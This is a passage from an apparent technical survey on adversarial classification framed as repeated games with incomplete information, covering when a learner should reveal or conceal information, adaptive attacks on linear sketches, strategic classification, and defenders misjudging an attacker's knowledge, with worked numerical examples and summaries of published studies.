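Short games fall in between. Over two rounds, the learner should toss a coin in the first and use its stronger feature in the second, when the adversary can no longer exploit what this reveals. Its average accuracy is then 0.6875. Over three rounds, it does best to reveal a little in the first round by using the stronger feature with probability 11/15, which gives an average of 0.6867. For longer games of T rounds, Renault's bound limits the learner's advantage over 0.675 to 0.2/√T, if we measure payoffs from 0.7, the middle of their range. That is at most 0.02 over 100 rounds and 0.002 over 10,000.

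The adversary can enforce the long-run limit without knowing the learner's strategy or relying on the prior. After each round, it calculates what the accuracy would have been if feature 1 were stronger and if feature 2 were, and it keeps a running average of each. If only the first average is above 0.675, it spoils feature 1 with probability 4/7. This brings the average down because the expected accuracy if feature 1 is stronger is then 0.671, whatever the learner does. If both averages are above 0.675, it uses a probability between 3/7 and 4/7 that depends on how far above they are. Renault shows that strategies of this kind, which go back to David Blackwell and Elon Kohlberg, push every such average down to its limit, with an error of order 1/√T.

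The learner's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the prior. If feature 1 is stronger and the adversary happens to spoil it in every round, a learner who tosses a coin has an accuracy of 0.65.

With more features, the learner should reveal part of what it knows. Suppose there are ten features, eight of them useless, and the adversary considers every placement of the two informative ones equally likely. A learner that ignored its information would mostly rely on useless features and have an accuracy of only 0.563. If it instead tosses a coin between the two informative features in every round, its accuracy is 0.675, because the adversary soon learns which two they are but never which is stronger.

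No strategy does better in the long run, because u never exceeds 0.675. Whatever the adversary believes, the features' average advantages over a coin toss add up to 0.7, and the learner gains most when this total is split equally between two features. The long-run accuracy is therefore 0.675 for every n, compared with 0.70 for n = 2 and 0.86 for n = 10 in a single round, because useless features protect the learner only until the adversary has watched it for a while.

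### Secrets the learner cannot afford to keep

In the Gaussian game, the learner does worse by concealing what the adversary does not know than by revealing it. Suppose that k = 1, so the adversary lacks only the sign of θ, and that both signs are equally likely, ‖θ‖ = 2 and ε = σ = 1. If the learner ignored the sign, its error would be 50 per cent even without an attack, whereas if it reveals the sign, its error is 15.9 per cent from then on.

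Measured as accuracy, u is 0.5 at p = 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 0.841 at p = 0 and p = 1, so the smallest concave function on or above it is the constant 0.841. The learner should therefore set w along θ from the start, even though this reveals the direction of θ to the adversary. Its error is 8.0 per cent in the first round and averages 15.1 per cent over ten rounds. With larger k, the same choice gives a lower first-round error, 2.3 per cent for k = 100, but from the second round the error is again 15.9 per cent if the adversary has seen w.

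The two games differ in how much the learner loses by not using what it knows. In the game with two informative features, it can ignore which one is better and lose little, but in the other game, it cannot classify at all if it ignores the direction of θ.

### What the adversary sees after each round

The theorem assumes that the adversary sees the learner's actions. The table shows how the long-run accuracy in the feature game with n = 2 depends on this assumption.

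| What the adversary sees after each round | Learner's long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 |
| The feature that the learner used | 0.675 |
| That feature and the learner's accuracy | 0.671 |

An adversary who sees nothing cannot learn, so the learner can use its stronger feature forever. An adversary who also sees the accuracy learns which feature is stronger as soon as it spoils the one the learner isn't using, because an unspoiled feature's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.8. If it saw only whether individual inputs were classified correctly, it would need longer, but the long-run accuracy would be the same. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) restates the theorem for players who observe only signals of each other's actions. The long-run value is still the smallest concave function above the value of the non-revealing game. When the adversary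 sees the accuracy, the learner cannot play without revealing which feature is stronger.

A learner may also face many adversaries who each attack once, as a spam filter does when spammers come and go. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player with a sequence of short-lived ones. If these players observe past actions perfectly, the informed player's payoff is still cav u. If they observe past actions imperfectly, the informed player can earn strictly more than against a single long-lived opponent, depending on the game's parameters.

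The theorem also assumes that the players care about the long-run average. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) allows any payoff that stays the same when finitely many rounds are changed. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, but the uninformed player may be unable to hold the informed player to that amount, and the game then has no value.

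Finding an optimal strategy is a separate problem from characterising the value. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) pointed out that researchers had not studied algorithms for computing optimal strategies, despite decades of theory on when to exploit information and when to conceal it.

Hiding information from the adversary can make the learner slower instead of less accurate. In *Private Sequential Learning*, the adversary sees the learner's questions but not the answers. The fastest way to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 is bisection, where the learner asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. But each new question reveals the previous answer, so the adversary learns the number too.

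To keep the adversary's chance of a good guess at or below 1/L, the learner needs at most

log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L

questions, where ε is the width of the interval in which it wants to place the number. If ε is about one millionth (2⁻²⁰), bisection takes 20 questions. Limiting the adversary's chance to one in eight takes at most 33. Asking about a million evenly spaced points would reveal nothing, since the questions would not depend on the answers, but the learner needs nothing so extreme.

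### How queries uncover a hidden subspace

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that a system's answers alone can be enough for an adversary to find a hidden subspace. They studied linear sketches, which are short summaries of long vectors. To summarize a vector x with n entries, an algorithm draws a matrix A with r rows and stores only the r numbers in Ax. It uses these numbers to estimate a property of x, such as its length.

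Every answer depends only on the projection of x onto the row space of A, a subspace of dimension at most r. The adversary does not know this subspace, but it can choose each vector it submits based on the answers to earlier ones. If it knew the subspace, it could easily defeat the sketch, because the sketch cannot distinguish the zero vector from a long vector orthogonal to the row space.

Hardt and Woodruff gave the algorithm an easy task. It must output 0 if the length of x is at most 1 and 1 if the length is at least B, and it may output either for lengths in between. Their theorem covers every sketch with r rows, for r up to n − O(log(nB)), which is close to the n rows needed to store x in full. For B of at least 2, an adversary can use a number of queries polynomial in r and B to find, with high probability, a distribution of inputs on which the sketch errs with constant probability.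 The same adversary works against every such sketch, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power.

Each correct answer reveals a little about the sketch's subspace, because correct answers have to vary with the projection of x. An algorithm that always gave the same answer would reveal nothing about its subspace, but it would fail the task. In the proof, either the sketch makes detectable mistakes or the adversary recovers nearly all of the subspace. The learner in the Gaussian game faces the same tradeoff between usefulness and secrecy.

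A polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. The proof uses batches of order B¹³n¹¹ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it shows that an attack is possible in principle, not how many queries one would need in practice. For a particular sketch, the number can be far smaller. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied a popular sketch for finding the largest entries of a vector. They showed that its standard estimator fails after a number of queries roughly proportional to the sketch's size, and proposed an estimator for a slightly modified sketch that can withstand a number roughly proportional to the size squared.

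The adversary has to adapt its queries to earlier answers. In Hardt and Woodruff's proof, it does so in at most r rounds, choosing all of a round's queries before the round begins. They show that if it had far fewer than r/log r rounds, the algorithm could answer each round with a fresh block of rows, and defeating it could take more than polynomially many queries. A learner with enough fresh randomness can therefore withstand the adversary by redrawing its secret often enough.

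The theorem is about estimating lengths and does not imply that an adversary can always recover the subspace that a classifier depends on. The algorithm also chose its hidden subspace and could in principle redraw A, whereas the learner cannot redraw θ, which is a fact about the data.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys what researchers have learned since. Its simplest example is a sketch that stores one number, the inner product of x with a random vector s whose entries are 1 or −1. On average, the square of this number equals the squared length of x, as long as x does not depend on s. If x equaled s, the squared length would be n, but the estimate would be n².

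Some algorithms leak little information because their answers rarely change. If data can only be added, the length of x only grows, so an algorithm that reports it to within a factor of two has to change its answer only about log n times. It can therefore resist adaptive inputs with little extra memory. When data can also be deleted, the answer can change many times, and Woodruff and Zhou report that every linear sketch then needs memory polynomial in n to be robust. They leave open whether non-linear sketches could do better.

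Differential privacy can limit the leak when answers change more often. It keeps an algorithm's outputs almost the same when any single piece of its hidden data changes. Woodruff and Zhou describe how researchers treat the algorithm's random choices as the data to protect, which also lets them measure how much the answers reveal. This gave a quadratic saving in memory over earlier robust methods. But the theorem still applies. Hardt and Woodruff note that no linear sketch can use differential privacy to answer polynomially many of their length queries correctly, even though private methods can answer a nearly exponential number of simple counting queries.

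### When nature redraws the secret

A secret loses its value in repeated play because θ stays the same. If nature chose the stronger of two features afresh before every round, what the adversary learned in one round would be useless in the next, and the learner could keep its accuracy of 0.70 forever. A state that changes gradually lies between these extremes. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) recalls a theorem of Renault's for a state that follows a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. If only one player observes the state, the long-run value of the game still exists, and its formula is very close to Aumann and Maschler's.

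Mansour and colleagues studied a repeated game of the redrawn kind, in which each round's payoff is an average over the learner's possible types. The learner uses a learning algorithm to choose its actions, and the adversary knows the distribution of types and tries to exploit the algorithm. They compared the adversary's payoff per round with the Bayesian Stackelberg value, which is what it would get per round if it announced its best fixed mixed strategy and each type responded optimally.

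Learning algorithms usually aim for low regret, meaning a total payoff almost as high as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. An adversary can always earn at least about the Stackelberg value against a low-regret learner by repeating its fixed strategy. Against some low-regret algorithms, it can earn much more by varying its play, because these algorithms respond to past play, which the adversary can shape to mislead them.

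In games without types, the learner can prevent this with an algorithm that has low swap regret. This means the learner would have gained almost nothing by following a rule such as "whenever you played action 1, play action 2 instead". Deng and colleagues had already shown that low swap regret is sufficient, and Mansour and colleagues proved that it is necessary. For any algorithm whose swap regret can reach R, they constructed a game in which the adversary earns R/2 more than its total Stackelberg payoff.

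Private types make protection harder. Running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type is not enough, because Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which the adversary still earns far more than the Stackelberg value. A learner has to consider its plans for all types together. They define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, that compares complete plans, each assigning an action to every type. Keeping it low is enough to protect the learner. In 2022 they conjectured that keeping it low is also necessary, but they proved this only for a weaker measure.

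The algorithm's running time grows quickly with the number of types. With N actions and C types there are V = N^C plans, and the algorithm has regret of order √(TV log V) and running time polynomial in V. The feature game has four plans when there are two features, but with ten features it has 90 types and 10⁹⁰ plans.

These precautions matter only when the game is not zero-sum. In the zero-sum case with redrawn types, a learner with low ordinary regret for each type does almost as well as if each type had played its best reply to the adversary's average attack. Averaged over the types, the payoff from those best replies is at least the value of the one-round game. In the feature game with n = 2, such a learner therefore has a long-run accuracy of at least 0.70, and the adversary gains nothing by varying its play. If the type is fixed, the adversary can adapt its average attack to that type,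 and low regret guarantees only 0.671.

Repetition can also inform the learner. In *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020), the learner does not know how strong the next attack will be. It plays repeatedly against a model of the adversary to estimate how often each strength occurs, then chooses among classifiers it has trained against different strengths. In tests on text data, this method lowered the total cost of classification without reducing accuracy.

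### When showing the drawn classifier helps the learner

In all these zero-sum games, the learner never gains by showing the adversary more. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, however, applicants want to be accepted, and the learner does better if they see the classifier it drew at random than if they see only the probabilities it drew from.

In a small example, applicants start either at a central point or at one of ten outer points. An applicant can stay put or move one step, between the centre and an outer point, at no cost. The learner has ten classifiers, each of which accepts only applicants at one outer point, and picks one uniformly at random.

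| Applicant | Error if applicants see only the probabilities | Error if applicants see the drawn classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, starts at the centre | 90% | 0% |
| Unqualified, starts at an outer point | 10% | 10% |
| Unqualified, starts at the centre | 10% | 100% |

A qualified applicant at the centre who sees the classifier moves to the right point and is accepted, as the learner wants. One who sees only the probabilities has to guess and is usually wrong. Unqualified applicants at the centre also benefit from seeing the classifier, but accepting them is a mistake for the learner. The paper measures regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those the best single classifier would have made. Any of the ten classifiers, if used openly, would accept every applicant at the centre, so the errors in the last row add nothing to the regret and those in the first row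 count in full.

The paper's general bounds show the same contrast. Let Δ be the largest number of points an applicant can reach in one step. If moves are free and applicants respond to the probabilities, a learner may have to make Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best single classifier. If they respond to the drawn classifier, the regret per round goes to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds grows only as T^(2/3) when the sequence of applicants is fixed in advance and as T^(3/4) when an adversary adapts it.

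The case for showing applicants the classifier depends on what they want. If they wanted to cause errors rather than be accepted, the qualified applicants at the centre would stay there and be rejected whether or not they saw the classifier. Showing it would then have no benefit, and the unqualified applicants at the centre would still exploit it.

The learner also keeps the drawn classifier secret from the adversary who picks the applicants. If that adversary saw it before choosing, it could send an unqualified person from the one outer point that the classifier accepts. The learner would then be wrong every time, while the best single classifier would be wrong on only about a tenth of the same people.

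## What the learner loses by misjudging the adversary's knowledge

So far the learner has known how much the adversary knows. A real learner has to guess, and may underestimate or overestimate the adversary's knowledge. The calculations for the Gaussian and feature games in this section come directly from the definitions, not from a published paper.

### Assuming too little knowledge

In the Gaussian game, the learner sets w along θ whether the adversary knows θ or knows only V and considers every direction in it equally likely. Misjudging the adversary's knowledge therefore doesn't change the learner's choice, but it does change the error the learner expects. With ‖θ‖ = 2, ε = σ = 1 and k = 10, a learner who wrongly believes the adversary knows only V expects an error of 2.8 per cent but gets 15.9 per cent. That difference could matter to someone deciding whether to use the classifier at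 all.

The learner loses accuracy if it wrongly thinks the adversary knows only the projection a, because it then tilts w towards the hidden part b. In the earlier example, with ‖a‖ = 1.6, s = 1.2, ε = σ = 1 and m = 10, the tilted w has ⟨w, θ⟩ = 1.79. An adversary who knows θ and the learner's rule pushes along w, which lowers this to 0.79 and raises the error to 21.5 per cent.

| | Adversary knows only a | Adversary knows θ |
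|---|---|---|
| Learner tilts w | 9.0% | 21.5% |
| Learner sets w along θ | 11.5% | 15.9% |

Wrongly assuming that the adversary is ignorant raises the learner's error by 5.6 percentage points, and wrongly assuming that it has full knowledge raises the error by 2.5 points. About half of the larger increase remains even if the adversary doesn't know about the tilt. If the adversary pushes along θ, as it would in the game with full knowledge, the error is 18.6 per cent.

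A learner who is unsure what the adversary knows can tilt less. When w turns away from θ by a small angle, the error against an adversary who knows only a falls in proportion to the angle, while the error against a fully informed adversary rises in proportion to the angle squared. Some tilt is therefore worthwhile unless the learner is certain that the adversary knows θ. If the two adversaries are equally likely, the best w is at about 45 degrees to a, compared with 37 degrees for θ and 63 degrees for the full tilt. The error then averages 13.3 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent for no tilt and 15.2 per cent for the full tilt.

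The tilt also increases the error if the learner is wrong about which part of θ the adversary knows. If the adversary knows b and pushes along it, the error is 18.6 per cent for the tilted classifier and 8.1 per cent for one that points along θ.

### How likely full knowledge must be before the learner mixes

In the feature game, a learner who wrongly assumes the adversary is ignorant has an accuracy of 0.50 instead of 0.671. The opposite mistake reduces accuracy less. With n = 10 and an adversary who knows only V, a learner who mixes as if the adversary knew everything achieves 0.809 instead of 0.86.

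Suppose that with n = 10 the adversary knows θ with probability q and otherwise knows only V. The learner uses its stronger feature with probability p and the weaker one otherwise. An ignorant adversary spoils a feature at random, which gives an accuracy of 0.86 with the stronger feature and 0.77 with the weaker one. An informed adversary spoils the stronger feature as long as p is at least 3/7. The learner's average accuracy is therefore

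q(0.8 − 0.3p) + (1 − q)(0.77 + 0.09p).

This rises with p if 0.09(1 − q) is greater than 0.3q, or equivalently if q is below 3/13, about 23 per cent. In that case the learner should always use its stronger feature. If q is above 3/13, the learner should lower p to 3/7 but no further, because below 3/7 the informed adversary would switch to the weaker feature.

| Probability that the adversary knows θ | Accuracy if the learner always uses the stronger feature | Accuracy if the learner mixes |
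|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | 0.809 |
| 10% | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| 23% | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.671 |

A small misjudgement near the threshold loses the learner little accuracy, because accuracy changes continuously there even though the strategy changes abruptly. If the learner puts q at 20 per cent when it is really 30, it fails to mix and loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. For n features the threshold is (n − 1)/(4n − 1), which is 1/7 for n = 2 and approaches 1/4 as n grows. A learner who thinks the probability that the adversary knows everything is at least 1/4 should therefore mix, however many useless features there are.

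### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers usually assume the worst rather than estimate what an adversary knows. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later stated this as "the enemy knows the system".

The principle still allows the learner one secret, the key, which the learner can replace if it leaks. In the feature game, the key is the outcome of the learner's random draw. The learner can publish the probabilities of the draw and still have an accuracy of 0.671 against an adversary who knows θ. The tilt in the Gaussian game does not satisfy the principle, because it relies on the adversary not knowing b, which is a property of the data that the learner cannot replace once the adversary finds it out.

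Assuming full knowledge also gives the learner a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary knows. In the feature game, a learner who mixes has an expected accuracy of at least 0.671, and in the Gaussian game, a learner who sets w along θ has an error of at most 15.9 per cent. The learner does not need to estimate q, and the guarantees remain valid if the adversary learns more over time.

The learner may not need this protection. In the Gaussian game above, the learner loses nothing by protecting itself when the adversary knows only V, and 2.5 percentage points when the adversary knows the projection. In the feature game with ten features, it loses 5.1 points. Whether protection is worthwhile depends on q. In the feature game, it is not worthwhile if the learner has good reason to put q well below 23 per cent, but a learner that cannot estimate q reliably has good reason to protect itself.

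Dritsoula and colleagues criticize a related worst-case assumption, that the attacker's goals are the exact opposite of the defender's. They argue that this assumption is too pessimistic and leads to poor performance. Their argument concerns only the attacker's goals, and an attacker with milder goals may still know everything.

### A defender who may not be facing an attacker

In the game that Dritsoula and colleagues study, the defender faces an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker earns a reward from an attack whether or not it is caught, but being caught lowers its payoff by c_d. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by c_fa. Both players know all these numbers and how ordinary users behave.

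Let r₁, r₂, … be the possible rewards in increasing order. The defender flags any behaviour at or above a random threshold on this scale. Except at the ends of the range it uses, it chooses the threshold rᵢ with probability

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d.

The chance of being caught then rises just fast enough to cancel the extra reward from a bolder attack, so the attacker is indifferent among the attacks in this range. The attacker, in turn, chooses the reward rᵢ with probability

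((1 − p)/p)(c_fa/c_d)P(rᵢ),

where P(rᵢ) is how often ordinary users behave in a way that would earn it. This makes the defender indifferent between flagging that behaviour and letting it pass.

In one of the paper's examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times. Ordinary users do so 20 times on average, and one agent in five is an attacker. The attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if caught, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. By the paper's formulas, the attacker accesses the server at least 23 times, and the defender flags an agent with i accesses, for i above 23, with probability (i − 23)/120. The defender catches only about 2 per cent of attackers and flags about 0.5 per cent of ordinary users. It protects the server mainly by deterrence, since the attacker could make 100 accesses but makes about 25 on average.

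Dritsoula and colleagues also tested what happens when one side misjudges what the other knows. At first the defender classifies users only by how often they access a valuable server, and the attacker knows this. The defender then secretly adds a second feature, the proportion of a user's connections that fail. The defender's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the change, and falls when the attacker finds out but the defender doesn't realise. If both players know about the second feature, the defender still does better than with one feature, but most of the benefit disappears. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the most useful feature is one the attacker doesn't know about, and that a feature the attacker can easily discover may not be worth collecting.

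A defender who does not realise that the attacker knows its secret can never do better than one who realises it. In this game, the attacker's best reply to any fixed defender strategy is also the worst reply for the defender, and the equilibrium strategy gives the defender the highest payoff against such replies. The equilibrium strategy also protects the defender against an irrational attacker, such as an automated script.

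### Several kinds of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* extends this game to several types of attacker, each with its own gains and losses. The number of possible classifiers grows very quickly with the number of features, but the defender's optimal strategy depends on only one number per type, the most an attacker of that type can gain against it.

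Let Uᵢ(v) be what type i gains from an undetected attack v, and Dᵢ(v) what it loses if the defender detects the attack. If the defender flags v with probability π, the attacker's expected gain is (1 − π)Uᵢ(v) − πDᵢ(v). To keep this at or below a limit Gᵢ, the defender needs

π ≥ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)).

The learner flags v with the smallest probability that satisfies this condition for every type, because flagging more often would only add false alarms. It still has to choose the limits Gᵢ, which the paper shows means maximising a concave function. Standard methods can do this.

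The paper's credit-card example has a single type of attacker, who gains the amount A of a fraudulent payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. The formula then becomes 1 − G/A for payments above G. The data cover 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. If blocking a valid payment costs the bank 0.6 per cent of the amount, the bank flags a payment of €700 about 90 per cent of the time. If it costs 7.4 per cent, the bank flags the same payment only about 10 per cent of the time. By the formula, the bank lets the attacker gain about €70 on average in the first case and €630 in the second.

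Another example has two types of attacker with opposite preferences. When the defender considers one type unlikely, that type can use more rewarding attacks, because stopping them isn't worth the false alarms. A defender who underestimates how common a type is will therefore let through attacks that are worth stopping. The defender can reduce this risk by learning from labelled data. In simulations with four types and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 inputs, 100 training examples were enough to find a nearly optimal strategy.

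These types differ in what attackers want, but the adversaries in the feature game above have the same aim and differ in what they know. The 23 per cent threshold therefore does not follow from the result with one number per type.

### Forecasting the attack without common knowledge

In both of these games, the players agree on the probabilities and know the possible payoffs. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. It is designed to help only the defender, who treats the attack as random and forecasts it by working through the attacker's decision. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to spam filtering, where spammers add innocent words to their messages.

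The learner running the spam filter does not know what a spammer gains from a delivered message, what the spammer loses by adding a word, or how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch each version. The learner assigns a probability distribution to each of these unknowns, repeatedly draws a value for each, and works out the spammer's best move for each set of values. The learner then estimates the probability that the spammer would turn a message x into x′ as the share of draws in which that change is the best move.

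When x′ arrives, the filter takes the probability of each spam message that could have become x′, multiplies it by the estimated probability of that change, and adds up the results. It then weights this total and the probability that a legitimate sender wrote x′ by how common spam is and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and compares the two.

Harsanyi's regress of beliefs reappears here, because the spammer's guess about the filter depends on what the spammer thinks the filter assumes about spammers. Naveiro and colleagues advise the defender to stop the regress at the level where it has no more information. In their tests, they centred the spammer's estimate on the filter's assessment and varied the spread around it.

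The experiment used 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and the spammer could add one word to each spam message. The table compares the paper's filter with naive Bayes, a standard filter that does not account for attackers.

| | Accuracy | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk analysis | 91.9% | 17.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 76.1% | 50.0% |

Naveiro and colleagues also report that naive Bayes flagged 68 per cent of legitimate emails in this test, but this cannot be right if its accuracy was 76.1 per cent, whereas a rate of about 6.8 per cent would fit. When spammers could add two words, a faster version of the new filter was 90.4 per cent accurate on the same data, compared with 72.4 per cent for naive Bayes. On a collection of Enron emails, the accuracies were 82.4 and 53.4 per cent.

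The new filter was more accurate on altered messages than naive Bayes was on unaltered ones. It was designed for spammers who change nearly every message, so it could classify as legitimate an email that no spammer would have produced. But if spammers stopped adding words, it would probably let through some spam that naive Bayes would catch, just as the tilted classifier in the Gaussian game does worse when there is no attack.

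Naveiro and colleagues then tested the filter against spammers whose beliefs differed from the forecast. They compared it with a game-theoretic filter that assumes an exact value for the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. When the spammer's beliefs were close to that value, the two filters performed about equally well, except that the new filter did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the beliefs were far from it, the new filter was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 89 per cent when the spammer's beliefs followed the type of distribution the filter assumed, and above 87 per cent when they did not.

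This is direct evidence that a defender can gain by allowing for uncertainty about its opponent. However, Naveiro and colleagues varied only one of the spammer's beliefs and centred the variation on the filter's forecast. A defender could lose much more if its forecast is wrong about what the spammer wants or can do.

### How little an attacker needs to know

In their 2013 experiments, Biggio and colleagues measured how much attackers lose by not knowing the classifier. They attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting about 100 different keywords in each file. Removing content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords.

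An attacker with perfect knowledge had the trained detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but had neither the detector nor its training data. It collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had been trained on, and submitted them to the detector for labels. It then trained a substitute detector on the labeled files and designed its attacks against the substitute.

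With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always got past a linear detector by adding five to ten keywords. With limited knowledge, it was only slightly less successful. It did about as well using the files' true labels, so it hardly needed access to the detector. Neural networks seemed much safer at first only because the attack could not find a direction in which to improve. When the attacker also tried to make its files resemble legitimate ones, it got past the networks far more often, with either level of knowledge.

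These detectors are old, and the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of current ones. They do show how an attacker can make up for missing knowledge by drawing data from the same source as the defender. This also works in the Gaussian game. Suppose the adversary knows a ten-dimensional V and collects ten labelled examples before the attack. It reverses the sign of those with label −1, averages all ten, and pushes along the result. Against a learner who sets w along θ, the error is then about 13.6 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without the examples and 15.9 per cent with full knowledge. A learner who counts on the adversary's ignorance should ask how easily the adversary could get such data.

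### Inferring what the adversary knows from its attacks

A learner might instead try to infer the adversary's knowledge from its actions. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by its knowledge (what it believes the defender's model to be), capability and objective. They prove that a single attack on a linear model cannot identify all three. Even a defender that knew two of them could not in general deduce the third, because for any values of the two there is a value of the third that makes the observed attack optimal.

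In the Gaussian game, the learner cannot tell from a shift along *a* whether the adversary knows only *a*, or knows *θ* but can change the data only within *V*.

Choi and colleagues look for the hypothetical attacker whose attacks would be closest to the observed ones. Their method requires the defender to know the original inputs and the general form of the attacker's problem. They give an estimate a score of 1 if it is as good as knowing the truth, 0 if it is no better than the initial guess, and a negative score if it is further from the truth than that guess.

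On linear models, the method usually reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but revealed little about the attacker. An attacker may use the same shift on every input, in which case further attacks add no information. With polynomial models, the best attack varies between inputs, and on artificial data the method recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost exactly. The attacker's knowledge was much harder to recover: with 12 input features, the score for recovering it was about 0.47 after 100 attacks and 0.50 after 5,000.

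The inferred attacker was still useful to the defender. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist it and compared the improvement with what they would have gained by knowing the true attacker. When the attacker's knowledge was unknown, linear models achieved 89 to 100 per cent of that gain on three real datasets. On handwritten digits they achieved 95 to 97 per cent, although the method had learned almost nothing about what the attacker knew. Defenders need to predict the attack, and attackers with different knowledge may attack in the same way.

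Knowing the true attacker could often improve results only slightly. For the handwritten digits, it raised the probability that the linear model gave to the correct answer by only 0.065. Choi and colleagues left out cases where perfect information would have made no measurable difference, and their attackers did not try to conceal anything.

An adversary that expects the learner to watch it may want to hide what it knows, but it can do so only by giving up some of its advantage. In the feature game with n = 10, suppose the learner can see which feature the adversary spoils, while the adversary sees nothing after each round. The learner initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the adversary knows θ, so it always uses its stronger feature. An informed adversary spoils that feature at once, while an ignorant one does so only one time in ten. If the learner sees its stronger feature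 spoiled, it should raise its estimate to 53 per cent and begin to mix between features.

The informed adversary could avoid this by spoiling a useless feature first, but it would gain nothing by waiting. The learner's accuracy in that round would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. Waiting would also keep the learner from mixing for one more round, but this would lower accuracy in the extra round only from 0.671 to 0.5.
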